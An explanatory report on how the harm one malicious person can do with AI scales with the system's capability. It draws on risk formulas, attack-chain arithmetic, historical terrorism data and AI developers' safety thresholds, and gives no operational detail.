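# How the harm one person can do with AI depends on how capable the AI is

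## What it means for harm to scale with capability

A person who wants to hurt others can use an AI system to plan, write code, find out why something failed, or do parts of the work outright. More capable systems presumably help such a person more, but researchers disagree about how much more. If someone planning an attack switches to a system that is twice as capable, the harm they can do might double. It might rise by less if the attack also needs things the system cannot supply, or by more if the better system lets one person do the work of many. It might also barely change over several such upgrades and then jump.

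AI companies measure capability and have to infer harm from it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a document that sets levels of dangerous capability and ties stronger safeguards to them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that these frameworks set thresholds on what a model can do, which is only the source of the risk. Such analyses often miss how attackers behave, whom they target and how the damage comes about. Forecasting damage from a test score requires a view on how the damage depends on the score.

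The actor here is one person, or a group small enough to act as one, who directs the AI system. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) also covers AI systems that escape human control and become threats in their own right, which is a separate problem.

### One attacker's harm and society's harm

Murray and colleagues, who work at the research organisation SaferAI, build their estimates from four factors:

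> expected harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

Expected harm is an average over what might happen in a given period, such as a year. The probability of success is itself a product, since an attack with several required steps works only if every step does. Damage per success is also called severity. "Uplift" is how much using AI increases any of the four factors.

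Leave out the number of actors and the formula gives the expected harm of one attacker. Put it back and the result is the harm to society, which can grow a great deal while each attacker stays about as dangerous as before. Some invented figures for one year show how far apart the two can drift:

| | Actors | Attempts each | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected harm, one actor | Expected harm, total |
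|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 1 | 10% | $1 million | $100,000 | $1 million |
| AI adds attackers and attempts | 50 | 2 | 10% | $1 million | $200,000 | $10 million |
| AI makes each attack bigger | 10 | 1 | 10% | $10 million | $1 million | $10 million |

Suppose AI adds attackers and attempts, so that total harm rises tenfold but one actor's harm only doubles. No single attack does more damage than before. If AI instead makes each attack bigger, total harm can rise by the same amount, but ten people acting as often as before can now each do ten times the damage. An insurer might price the two situations alike, but a government that fears one catastrophic attack would not see them as equivalent. Murray and colleagues make a similar distinction, writing that language models can raise both the "quality" and the "quantity" of attacks.

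The separation is less clean when damage varies from one success to the next. Ten times as many successful attacks means ten times as many draws from the same distribution, so the largest loss tends to be larger. How much larger depends on how thick the tail is, meaning how slowly the chance of very large losses falls off. If the chance that damage exceeds *x* falls as 1/*x*², ten times as many successes typically make the largest loss about three times as large (the square root of ten). If it falls only as 1/*x*, the largest loss typically becomes about ten times as large. So in a thick-tailed field, more successes make the worst case worse even if the distribution of damage stays the same. Murray and colleagues concede that their method probably understates total risk in such fields, and they want analysts to model the tails separately.

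The factors also affect one another. More people will presumably try an attack if it is more likely to work. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this link but leave it out of their model to keep the computation manageable. The Federation of American Scientists uses a coarser formula, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, and treats it as a rule of thumb because attackers adapt and weak points shift as defenders respond.

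When several factors rise with capability, their effects multiply. If doubling capability doubled all four factors, total harm would rise sixteenfold and one actor's harm eightfold, even though each factor grew only in proportion to capability. That could not continue for long, because a probability cannot exceed 1, so the success rate of an attack that already works half the time can double only once.

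### Capability has no natural unit

Four shapes of growth come up often in this debate. If *H* is harm and *C* is capability, growth is proportional when doubling *C* always doubles *H*. It is slower than proportional when doubling *C* raises *H* but less than doubles it, and faster than proportional when doubling *C* more than doubles *H*. The curves *H* = *kC*^*b*, with *k* a constant, can describe all three. Doubling *C* doubles *H* at *b* = 1, raises it by about 41% at *b* = ½, and quadruples it at *b* = 2. The fourth shape, stepwise growth, does not fit this formula because *H* stays flat over a range of *C*, jumps at a threshold, and may then go flat again.

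All of this assumes that capability is a number that can be doubled. But capability has no standard unit, and the several ways of measuring it give different sizes for the same improvement. Suppose an AI system gets three upgrades in a row, and each one adds 5 points to its score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), doubles the length of task it can complete, and multiplies the human labour it can replace by ten. Suppose each upgrade also doubles the harm a malicious user can do, so that after all three the harm is eight times what it was at the start.

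If we measure capability by task length, which also grew eightfold, the eightfold growth in harm is exactly proportional. If we measure it by labour replaced, which grew a thousandfold, harm grew much more slowly than capability (*b* is about 0.3). And if we measure it by a benchmark score that rose from 60 to 75, harm appears to have grown far faster than capability, because the score rose by only a quarter. The attacker, the system and the victims are the same in all three descriptions, so the claim that harm grows "in proportion to capability" is meaningless unless whoever makes it says how they are measuring capability.

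Measuring an AI's capability by the labour it replaces assumes that a shortage of labour is what holds attackers back, which people disagree about. The argument for this measure is that an attacker cares about how much work gets done.

Some claims hold on any scale of capability. If harm is flat across a range of systems, it stays flat however we measure those systems. A true jump also remains a jump, though a steep rise can look gentle on a scale that stretches that part of the range. We can also compare factors without choosing a unit, for example by asking whether the upgrade that doubled the number of attackers also raised the damage each could do. These claims are easier to test than claims about proportion.

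Murray and colleagues tried to link benchmark scores to risk. They judged a direct formula infeasible because the dynamics that lead from capability to harm are too complex, so they used expert judgement instead. They rank a benchmark's tasks from easiest to hardest, then ask specialists to suppose that a given task is the hardest one a system can reliably solve (more than nine times in ten). The specialists estimate, for example, the chance that a criminal group with full access to the system could develop a certain kind of malware. Murray and colleagues aim to repeat this for about five tasks of rising difficulty and interpolate between the estimates. The resulting curve can show whether risk climbs steadily or stays flat and then jumps. Its steepness is less informative, because the ranking doesn't show how much harder one task is than another.

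### Tools that leave steps to people, and AGI

AI systems differ in whether people must still do part of the work, and this difference does not depend on a scale. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do essentially all the cognitive work a skilled human can, so it can stand in for a whole team. In this report, a sub-AGI tool is a system that helps with or automates some steps of a project and leaves the rest to people.

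*The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the most detailed description of a system past that line. The "powerful AI" it describes is more capable than AGI needs to be. It outperforms a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and can use every interface available to a person working at a computer, including to order materials and direct experiments. Its owner can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, either on separate tasks or together. It has no physical form, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The response time of the physical world may limit its speed.

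A system might outperform every specialist at nine steps of a project and still be a sub-AGI tool if a person has to do the tenth, because the harm then still depends on finding someone who can. This also varies by project, since a system that can run a fraud campaign from start to finish may leave most of the work of a biological attack to people. With AGI, the attacker's own expertise largely stops mattering, but the attacker still needs what thinking cannot replace, such as materials, physical access, time, and the wish to do harm.

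### The worry before AI assistants

The fear that technology would let individuals cause mass destruction predates today's AI systems. Its best-known statement is Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, was writing about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He argued that nuclear weapons had needed rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and that biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to need large-scale activity. The new technologies would need neither large facilities nor rare materials: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and feared "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

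Joy's argument makes two claims, which the four-factor formula separates. The first is that more people can attack if knowledge is all they need. The second is that attacks can be more severe, because engineered organisms and tiny robots can copy themselves, whereas a bomb goes off once, so the damage no longer depends on how much the attacker puts in. A small improvement in what one person can do could therefore increase harm by a very large amount, provided it enables that person to make something that spreads by itself.

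Shortly before the publication of his 2003 book *Our Final Century?*, Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, warned that in 20 to 25 years, or about 2023 to 2028, ordinary individuals would hold power comparable to that of nuclear-armed states, according to a Fortune report relayed by the Times Higher Education. He made a public bet that bioterror or a biological accident would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side in 2017, with $400 at stake.

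Rees and Pinker discussed their bet in a joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021). Covid-19 had killed far more than a million people, but the terms excluded natural pandemics. Neither man thought a laboratory leak could be ruled out, so they put off settling. Pinker argues that few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of them have the knowledge, skill, intelligence and discipline to engineer a pathogen. He adds that complex plots tend to fail through mishap, incompetence, defection or surveillance. Rees replies that rare extremes dominate the total risk, and that a single success is too many if its damage cascades around the world. Both could be right, because Pinker is talking about how many capable attackers there are and how often they succeed, while Rees is talking about how severe the harm could be.

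The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the worry precise with a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret, because other physicists would have discovered it too. A government could have closed physics departments, but the banned researchers would have worked out what the ban was meant to hide, and the government could not have confiscated all the glass and metal. Sooner or later nihilists, extortionists and people who merely wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities. Physics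 happened to make bombs difficult to build, so the world avoided this without anyone's foresight.

Bostrom hypothesises that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless states acquire far greater powers of policing and global governance. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. His argument needs only a small group of people who would destroy civilisation even at great personal sacrifice, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual". He adds that the more damage one incident does, the harder it can be to bring about and still leave the world vulnerable. In terms of the formula, the danger depends on the product, which can be large with many moderately destructive attackers or a few enormously destructive ones.

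He regards the hypothesis as an open question and thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance as the remedy. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, sets out a rough converse, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to arrive, and suggests thinking of the two as ends of a continuum. Nielsen also observes that whether a simple recipe for catastrophe exists depends on more than the laws of physics. For example, whether a pathogen can start a pandemic depends on how well existing immune systems cope with it.

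If there is no easy way to cause mass destruction, a more capable AI cannot reveal one to its user, and the harm that user can do is limited however capable the AI becomes. But if easy ways exist and remain undiscovered because people lack the necessary understanding, more capable AI can help find them.

### Ability and motive

Amodei takes up Joy's passage and asks why the danger has stayed small for so long. Large-scale destruction requires both ability and motive, and he thinks the two may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined temperament and a lot to lose. Such a person seldom wants to kill large numbers of strangers, and most people with that motive lack the training and patience. Joy had touched on this idea when he called it lucky that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, was a mathematician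 and not a molecular biologist.

Amodei lists exceptions. Kaczynski evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of them used a contagious agent, and Amodei thinks this was because even they lacked the ability.

He argues that AI could break the correlation by separating ability from training. He imagines a system that does more than recite facts. It would guide a person of average ability through a process lasting weeks or months and help whenever something went wrong, much as a technician helps a customer fix a computer over the phone. The loner with the motive would then have a virologist's ability without the years of study that may select for people with better things to live for.

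Pinker's multiplication shows how much AI could increase the number of capable attackers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 people have the motive and one in 10,000 of them has the skill. The expected number of capable attackers is 0.01. If AI raises the share with sufficient skill to one in ten, the expected number is 10, a thousandfold increase, even if no attack is worse than a skilled attacker could already have managed. Once everyone with the motive has the ability, further improvement in the AI adds no more attackers. After that, extra harm has to come from more attempts, better odds of success or greater severity. Amodei expects some increase in severity, since people who already have expertise may become able to do still larger damage.

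Most objections to Amodei's argument are about whether AI supplies the ability to do harm. The objection he considers strongest is that even if it does, people may not use it. Disturbed individuals behave unpredictably, but they may have little reason to choose a biological attack. It may well infect the attacker, it cannot easily target particular people, and it offers little to someone with military fantasies. It may also take months of careful work, which could demand more patience than most such people have. Amodei accepts that this might protect us but calls it flimsy protection, because motives change and ideologically driven terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, have shown plenty of patience.

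The disagreement is hard to settle by waiting to see whether an attack happens. Amodei thinks an attack is unlikely to come as soon as it becomes widely possible, but he worries about the risk adding up over millions of people and a few years. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. But few people with the motive had the skill during those years, so the bound is much less informative about a world in which many of them do.

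## The view that harm grows no faster than capability

Amodei's worry is strongest if people mainly lack the skill to carry out an attack. A more reassuring view is that they mostly lack other things: materials, access to a target, money, patience, or any wish to hurt people. AI supplies little of these, so a more capable system should increase the harm one person can do at most in proportion to its capability, and usually by less.

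Suppose an attack takes one person 100 days: 60 for reading, planning and working out what went wrong, and 40 for waiting for deliveries, building things and travelling. An AI system that makes the thinking ten times faster cuts the total to 46 days, so the attacker works a little over twice as fast. A system that makes it a hundred times faster cuts the total to about 41 days. Even instant thinking leaves the other 40 days, so the attacker can never work more than two and a half times as fast as before, a limit that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Harm keeps pace with capability only if the attack requires nothing but thinking.

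The argument relies on the assumption that thinking cannot replace the other ingredients. A cleverer plan might need fewer materials or less waiting, which would also shorten the 40 days. People who hold this view expect such substitution to be limited.

### Capability and power

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, much as electricity and the internet did. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools.

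Narayanan and Kapoor use the distinction between capability and power mainly to discuss AI systems that escape human control. They accept that capability may increase indefinitely but want to stop it from turning into power. The same reasoning applies to a person who uses AI to do harm. Someone who gets excellent advice from an AI still has the same amount of money and the same access to secure places.

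The distinction also explains why test scores may overstate danger. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is very little evidence of whether it could practise law, because the exam tests recall of the subject and mostly leaves out the skills lawyers use at work. If the same is true of tests of dangerous knowledge, a system's score could rise a lot before its user became much more dangerous.

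Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known argument is that society adopts new technology slowly, since firms have to redesign their work around it and satisfy regulators. Those delays don't apply to attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, and base their case about misuse on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability and how well society can absorb attacks.

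They want the main defences to be "downstream" of the AI model, where an attacker has to act in the world. They argue that training a model to refuse harmful requests is brittle because the harm usually depends on context that the model lacks. A biological attacker still has to obtain materials, access specialised equipment and apply hands-on know-how. Governments can make each of these steps harder by requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and by tracking dangerous materials. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI.

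Somebody still has to build these defences, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government has a poor record of doing so. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, no US rule required anyone to screen DNA orders in early 2026. The physical step may still be hard for an attacker, but if so, the difficulty comes from the laboratory work and has little to do with policy.

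### Deadlier weapons and the people they kill

The technology writer Kevin Kelly goes further in *Myth of the Lone Villain*, a 2012 post on his blog The Technium that he later updated for AI. He proposes that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He asked weapons experts how many people one attacker could kill, and their answers stayed in the hundreds, whether the attacker used fire, poison, a machine gun or a drone, or sank a ship.

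For groups, Kelly divides the deaths by the number of people involved. The 19 hijackers of September 11 killed about 3,000 people, or roughly 150 each, and the figure falls if one counts the people who supported them. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people to build the atomic bomb, and the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed between 100,000 and 400,000 people, or about one to three per employee. Kelly's explanation is that killing many people at once is complicated and takes cooperation, and that each extra person the plot needs may refuse or resist.

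This informal count covers only deaths. The security technologist Bruce Schneier claims the opposite in *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?*, writing that one attacker or a small group "can cause more destruction than ever before". His examples include malware, guns and explosives. Both men may be right, since a lone programmer can damage computers on every continent without killing anyone.

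Kelly's ratios also pose a problem for his own view. If the need for helpers limits a lone villain, then an AI that does the work of 100 helpers removes that limit, and the plot no longer involves 100 people who might have gone to the police. Kelly grants that this may become possible, and replies that society can use the same AI systems to identify and block such plots. That may be true, but it is a different argument, since it relies on opponents keeping up with individuals rather than on individuals staying weak.

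There are better records for armies than for lone killers. *Handbook on Ground Forces Attrition in Modern Warfare* (Dupuy, Brinkerhoff and colleagues, 1986) rates weapons with an index developed by the military historian Trevor Dupuy. The index estimates how many casualties a weapon could cause in an hour against people standing one to a square metre, given its rate of fire, reliability, accuracy, range and other features. A longbow scores 36, a First World War machine gun 3,463, and a 155 mm "Long Tom" artillery gun about 1.2 million.

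Over the same centuries, the share of soldiers hit on a day of battle fell. Around 1630, the winning side lost about 15% of its men per day and the losing side 30%. By about 1848, the figures were 8% and 15%. Dupuy and colleagues attribute the long decline mainly to armies spreading out as weapons improved. The table gives their figures for an army of 100,000.

| Period | Area occupied (sq km) | Lethality of the army's weapons (antiquity = 1) | Lethality index per square metre |
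|---|---|---|---|
| Antiquity | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Napoleonic Wars | 20 | 2.8 | 0.27 |
| American Civil War | 26 | 7.2 | 0.55 |
| First World War | 250 | 117 | 0.94 |
| Second World War | 2,750 | 641 | 0.47 |
| Arab-Israeli War of 1973 | 3,500 | 825 | 0.47 |

By the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, an army's weapons were 825 times as lethal as in antiquity, but the army was spread over 3,500 times the area, so lethality per square metre had dropped by about three-quarters. Loss rates in that war were similar to those in intensive battles of the Second World War, according to the Dupuy Institute, and both were lower than in the First World War.

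The decline is better established than Dupuy's explanation for it. Lawrence (1996), in *The Effects of Dispersion on Combat*, examined a database of 605 engagements and found that daily losses stayed roughly level from 1600 to 1815, then fell steadily and settled at a much lower level. He looked for a mathematical relation between dispersion and casualties but couldn't find one that fitted. He suspects that longer firing ranges and better use of cover matter as well.

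The comparison with war gives only limited reassurance about attacks by one person. Soldiers became safer per day because they changed how they fought, but the residents of a city can't spread out over thousands of times the area, as armies did. Soldiers also sometimes adapted late. In the mid-nineteenth century, a new conical bullet raised the effective range of an infantry rifle from under 200 metres to over 1,000, and casualty rates doubled in the wars of 1861 to 1871 before falling again. Battles also grew longer, so a lower daily casualty rate doesn't mean a safer war. Between 1400 and 2013, war deaths per head of population showed almost no long-run trend, but they varied by orders of magnitude.

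Computing is a closer precedent for AI. It has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s. Criminals got cheap computers too, and viruses and ransomware became a lasting problem, but they never consumed a large share of the internet economy. If the harm from cybercrime had grown a thousandfold over that period (an invented figure), the exponent *b* in the formula *H* = *kC*^*b* would be only about 0.4, far below the value of 1 at which harm grows in proportion to capability.

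However, a low share of losses is partly a result of caution. Businesses moved valuable things online when encryption and other defences made it reasonably safe, and they would have kept more offline if attacks had been worse. A similar but even weaker argument from biology is that the cost of reading a human genome fell about a millionfold with no visible rise in biological attacks. For most of that fall, the price was still far more than a lone attacker could pay, and reading DNA is not the same as building an organism.

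### Why there is so little terrorism

David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that people should first ask why terrorism is so rare. He says most people are busy and don't want to do it. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biology and biomedical science. Yet the deadliest biological attack in the country's modern history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people.

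Two of the capable attackers Amodei lists also did less damage than their intelligence and training might suggest. Ivins's attack, if he did send the anthrax letters, killed five people, and Kaczynski's bombs killed three.

Aum Shinrikyo fits the view less well. The cult had made enough sarin for a far larger attack and had planned to release it as an aerosol, which could have killed hundreds of people and perhaps thousands. Instead, its members punctured plastic bags with umbrella tips and let the liquid leak onto the floors of subway trains. Manheim says they never worked out where and how to release it. They had the motive, the material and the access, so most of the passengers were saved by the cult's lack of know-how. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies pandemic risk, thinks this operational side of an attack is less well understood than the laboratory side. AI systems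 are already good at some kinds of logistics.

The number of doctorates is also weaker evidence than it looks. It shows that people who finish a long scientific training almost never become mass killers, which Amodei already assumes. It is not evidence about the untrained people he worries about.

Some specialists in extremism think lack of skill has always limited mass-casualty attacks more than lack of motivation. Klempner (2026) makes this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, reasoning that people need special knowledge to carry out mass harm but not to want it. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, describes terrorists' unconventional weapons since September 11 as crude and of low lethality, and predicts that AI and synthetic biology will change that. There are few cases to test these claims against. Steph Batalis,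 of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it very hard to say whether the barrier was knowledge or something else.

### Fraud, where the limits are easier to see

Fraud is a good place to look for harm that grows in proportion to capability, because it happens constantly and consists mostly of writing and talking, which AI does well. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a phishing attack on a company's employee. The attacker scans social media for personal details, picks out targets, writes each one a tailored message and exploits the passwords that come back. No single task is malicious in itself, and a model can't distinguish a thief's request for a persuasive email from a marketer's.

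AI brings the cost of each scam message close to zero, but a victim still has to notice the message, believe it and pay. The criminal then has to move the payment before a bank freezes it, often through accomplices' accounts.

Take a fraudster with invented figures who sends 100,000 messages a month. One message in 10,000 leads to a payment, and the average payment is $2,000, so the takings are $20,000. The fraudster's accomplices can launder up to $100,000 a month. If AI doubles the number of messages, the takings double to $40,000, and at five times as many messages they reach $100,000. Up to that point harm has grown in exact proportion to output. With a hundred times as many messages, victims would send $2 million if they kept responding at the same rate, but the fraudster could still launder only $100,000. Output has grown a hundredfold and the fraudster's takings fivefold. (Victims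 may lose more than the criminal keeps, if banks freeze payments but cannot return them.)

Victims would probably not keep responding at the same rate either. People read a limited number of messages, and other fraudsters with the same tools are competing for their attention. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that email filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training have improved over decades of dealing with human fraudsters. These defences can catch a phishing message whether a person or an AI wrote it, although defenders will have to strengthen them.

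All of these limits could change. AI might write messages that more people believe, or help a criminal recruit and manage more accomplices. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest. If they are wrong, the number of messages and the response rate will both rise. The criminal's takings depend on the two multiplied together, so they could for a while grow faster than either.

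Nautilus' *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* (2019) takes up a scenario from Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum's book *The Future of Violence*, in which one man in Nigeria uses malware to spy on women and teenage girls and blackmail them. The real offender was in California, and the FBI caught him, but he might have escaped punishment if he had been in another country. Digital tools let him reach many victims at a distance. Most of the extra harm came from the number of victims, each of whom lost about as much as a blackmail victim would have before these tools existed. He still had to extort them one at a time, and the harm did not spread from one victim to the next as an infection would.

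National fraud losses are a poor guide to how much more each criminal is stealing. The total also rises when more people commit fraud, and victims often can't tell whether the criminal used AI.

### How much the record can rule out

Terrorism data appear to support this view. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, studied 9,101 deadly attacks between 1968 and June 2006, which killed an average of 4.35 people each. The average time between the most severe attacks was about 6.9 days from 1977 to 1997 and 5.3 days from 1998 to 2006, a small difference given how much the interval varied. Personal computers, mobile phones and the internet all spread during those years, with no clear change in how often the most severe attacks happened.

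Weapons did make a difference. Among attacks that hurt or killed anyone, those with knives caused about 2.4 casualties on average, those with firearms 4.1 and those with explosives 18.9. But the way attackers organise may matter as well. In *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks*, Clauset and a co-author (2009) analyse a mathematical model in which terrorist cells merge and break up. The model roughly reproduces the observed pattern of attack sizes. If large attacks depend on large groups, a lone attacker is limited for the reason Kelly gives, but only until AI can replace the group.

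The averages obscure the deadliest attacks, which matter most for catastrophe. Among attacks that killed at least 12 people, the chance that an attack kills more than *x* falls roughly as 1/*x*^1.4, so an attack ten times as deadly is only about 24 times as rare. The deadliest attack in the data is the September 11 attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people. Applied to the 547 attacks in this range, the fitted curve gives an expected number that deadly of about 0.3, or roughly a one in four chance of at least one. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, compared several curves and put the chance at 11–35%.

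On these estimates, the worst attack of the period was less likely to happen than not. Without it, the deadliest attack in four decades would have killed about 500 people, and an analyst might have taken that as the most a small group could do. September 11 killed nearly six times as many. Forecasting from such data is also hard. A published *Discussion* of Clauset and Woodard's paper (2014) notes that their estimates of the chance of another attack on that scale between 2012 and 2021 ran from 4% to 94%, depending on the curve and on how often attacks were assumed to happen.

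Biological attacks have been too rare to give much of a distribution to extrapolate from. The 2007 data contain only 19 chemical or biological attacks that hurt anyone. The Tokyo sarin attack accounts for about 96% of the recorded casualties, and Clauset and colleagues consider the count for that attack too high. A curve fitted mostly to attacks with bombs and guns can't predict what a weapon that copies itself would do.

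This record is also a weak guide to what happens once a tool supplies the skill, because the older tools in it left most of the skill to the user. A rifle owner still had to learn tactics, and the owner of a cheap computer still had to know how to program in order to write malware. More years of the same data would not show whether skill was the real limit. Researchers need other evidence, such as laboratory trials in which novices attempt the work with an AI system's help.

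## The view that harm rises in steps

A serious attack usually needs many steps to go right one after another, and an attacker who completes most of them may still achieve nothing. An AI system could therefore get much better at helping with every step while its user kept failing, until one more modest improvement let the user succeed. People who hold this view expect harm to stay low over a long range of capability, then climb quickly and level off, so decades without a catastrophe are only weak evidence against their view.

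### How small gains per step add up

Suppose an attack needs *n* steps, all of them have to succeed, and each succeeds with probability *p* whatever happened in the others. A sequence like this is an attack chain, and its chance of success is

> *p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*^*n*

Researchers test AI systems on a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps. For a chain of that length, the formula gives:

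| Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all 32 succeed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

A system that succeeds at each step 90% of the time looks competent at any single task, but it completes the whole attack only about once in 30 attempts. If its success rate per step rises to 98%, the whole attack works about half the time, even though tests of the individual steps would show only a slight improvement.

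A 1% gain in *p* raises the chain's chance of success by about *n*%, because the gain applies at each of the *n* steps. For 32 steps, the gains compound to 37%. If we measured capability by reliability per step and held attempts and damage constant, the exponent *b* in *H* = *kC*^*b* would be 32.

But this source of growth runs out. Raising the success rate of each step from 90% to 99% multiplies the chain's chance of success by 21, while raising it from 99% to 100% multiplies it by only 1.38. After that, an attacker who wants to do more harm has to attack more often or make each attack more damaging.

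One way to do more damage is to attempt an attack with more steps. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the longest chain that works at least half the time has about 0.69/(1 − *p*) steps, which is roughly 7 steps at 90% reliability and 69 at 99%. Halving the failure rate per step roughly doubles that length. As a system steadily improved, one kind of attack after another would therefore become feasible, and each would bring a separate rise in harm.

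How sudden each rise looks depends on how fast the AI gets more reliable at each step. Suppose each new model halves the failure rate per step, starting from 10%. The success rate of the 32-step chain goes from 3% to 19%, then 44%, then 67%. The success rate of a 320-step chain rises almost identically over three halvings, but starting from a failure rate of 1% per step. So a longer chain delays the rise without making it sharper, and even a fast rise takes a few generations of models.

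If an attacker can retry each failed step once without penalty, the chance of success at each step rises from 90% to 99%, and the chance of completing all 32 rises from 3% to 72% with no change in the AI. The formula fits best where a mistake alerts the defenders or uses up something the attacker can't replace.

### When one step holds back the rest

AI is unlikely to improve every step equally. Suppose it makes 31 of the 32 steps more reliable but leaves the last one with a success probability *q* of 2%. If each of the other steps succeeds with probability *p*, the chain succeeds with probability *q* × *p*^31, which can never exceed *q*. Raising *p* from 90% to 99% increases the attack's chance of success from about 0.08% to 1.5%, and making those 31 steps perfect increases it to only 2%.

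The step that stays at 2% is a bottleneck, a required step that AI does not make easier and that limits the whole chain. Once the other steps are nearly reliable, harm stays flat until the bottleneck becomes easier too. If a new tool then raised that step's success rate from 2% to 50%, the attack would succeed 25 times as often.

The view that harm grows no faster than capability also depends on the expectation that bottlenecks, such as deliveries and physical access, will last. People who expect harm to rise in steps think some of these bottlenecks will not last.

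This makes it important to find the bottleneck in advance. Murray and colleagues point out that a single capability can unlock a whole way of attacking, and that a capability of little concern by itself may become dangerous when combined with another. They describe a method by Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) that counts a step as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the attack's total resources, and then measures how much AI reduces the resources needed for that step. Murray and colleagues prefer to look for steps that are unlikely to succeed. The two tests can pick out different steps, since the steps that take the most resources aren't always the ones most likely to fail.

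Analysts can also see a bottleneck where there isn't one, because attackers often have several ways to complete a step. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of breaking into a network by tricking an employee or exploiting a software flaw. If the first works 20% of the time and the second 30%, and the two are independent, an attacker who tries both gets in 44% of the time. Such a step holds the attacker back only if every route is hard. For this reason, Anterola and colleagues think that simply multiplying the probabilities of each step understates the risk of biological attacks. They still expect the physical and hands-on stages to limit such attacks for now, but they think those barriers are eroding and want them monitored.

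### The O-ring theory

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), by the economist Michael Kremer, applies similar arithmetic to ordinary production. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in one of its boosters, even though thousands of other parts had worked. In Kremer's model, a product's value depends on the quality of every task multiplied together, so a firm can't make up for one bad worker by hiring good ones for the other tasks.

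Good work on one task is therefore worth more when people do the other tasks well. Kremer used this to explain why skilled workers tend to work at the same firms, and why small differences in skill can lead to large differences in output and pay.

Under this model, AI help with a single step would add most to the chances of attackers who are already good at the other steps. Suppose a tool raises the chance of completing one step from 50% to 90%. A skilled group that completes all the other steps 80% of the time goes from a 40% chance of success to 72%. A novice who completes them 1% of the time goes from 0.5% to 0.9%. Both become 1.8 times as likely to succeed, but the group gains 32 percentage points and the novice gains 0.4.

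Amodei's loner becomes dangerous only when AI helps with every step the loner is bad at. Partial help mostly makes experts more dangerous, and few experts want to kill strangers.

Kremer also assumes that quantity can't replace quality, which is often false for attackers. Someone who can make 100 independent attempts at an attack with a 3% success rate has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A chain of steps protects a target much better when each attempt takes months of work than when it costs a few dollars of computing.

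### Where developers draw the line

AI companies' safety frameworks use thresholds to divide capability into steps. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and Anthropic has CB-1 and CB-2 for chemical and biological weapons. The table draws mainly on the comparison by Anterola and colleagues.

| Developer and field | Lower level | Higher level |
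|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole engineering cycle without people |
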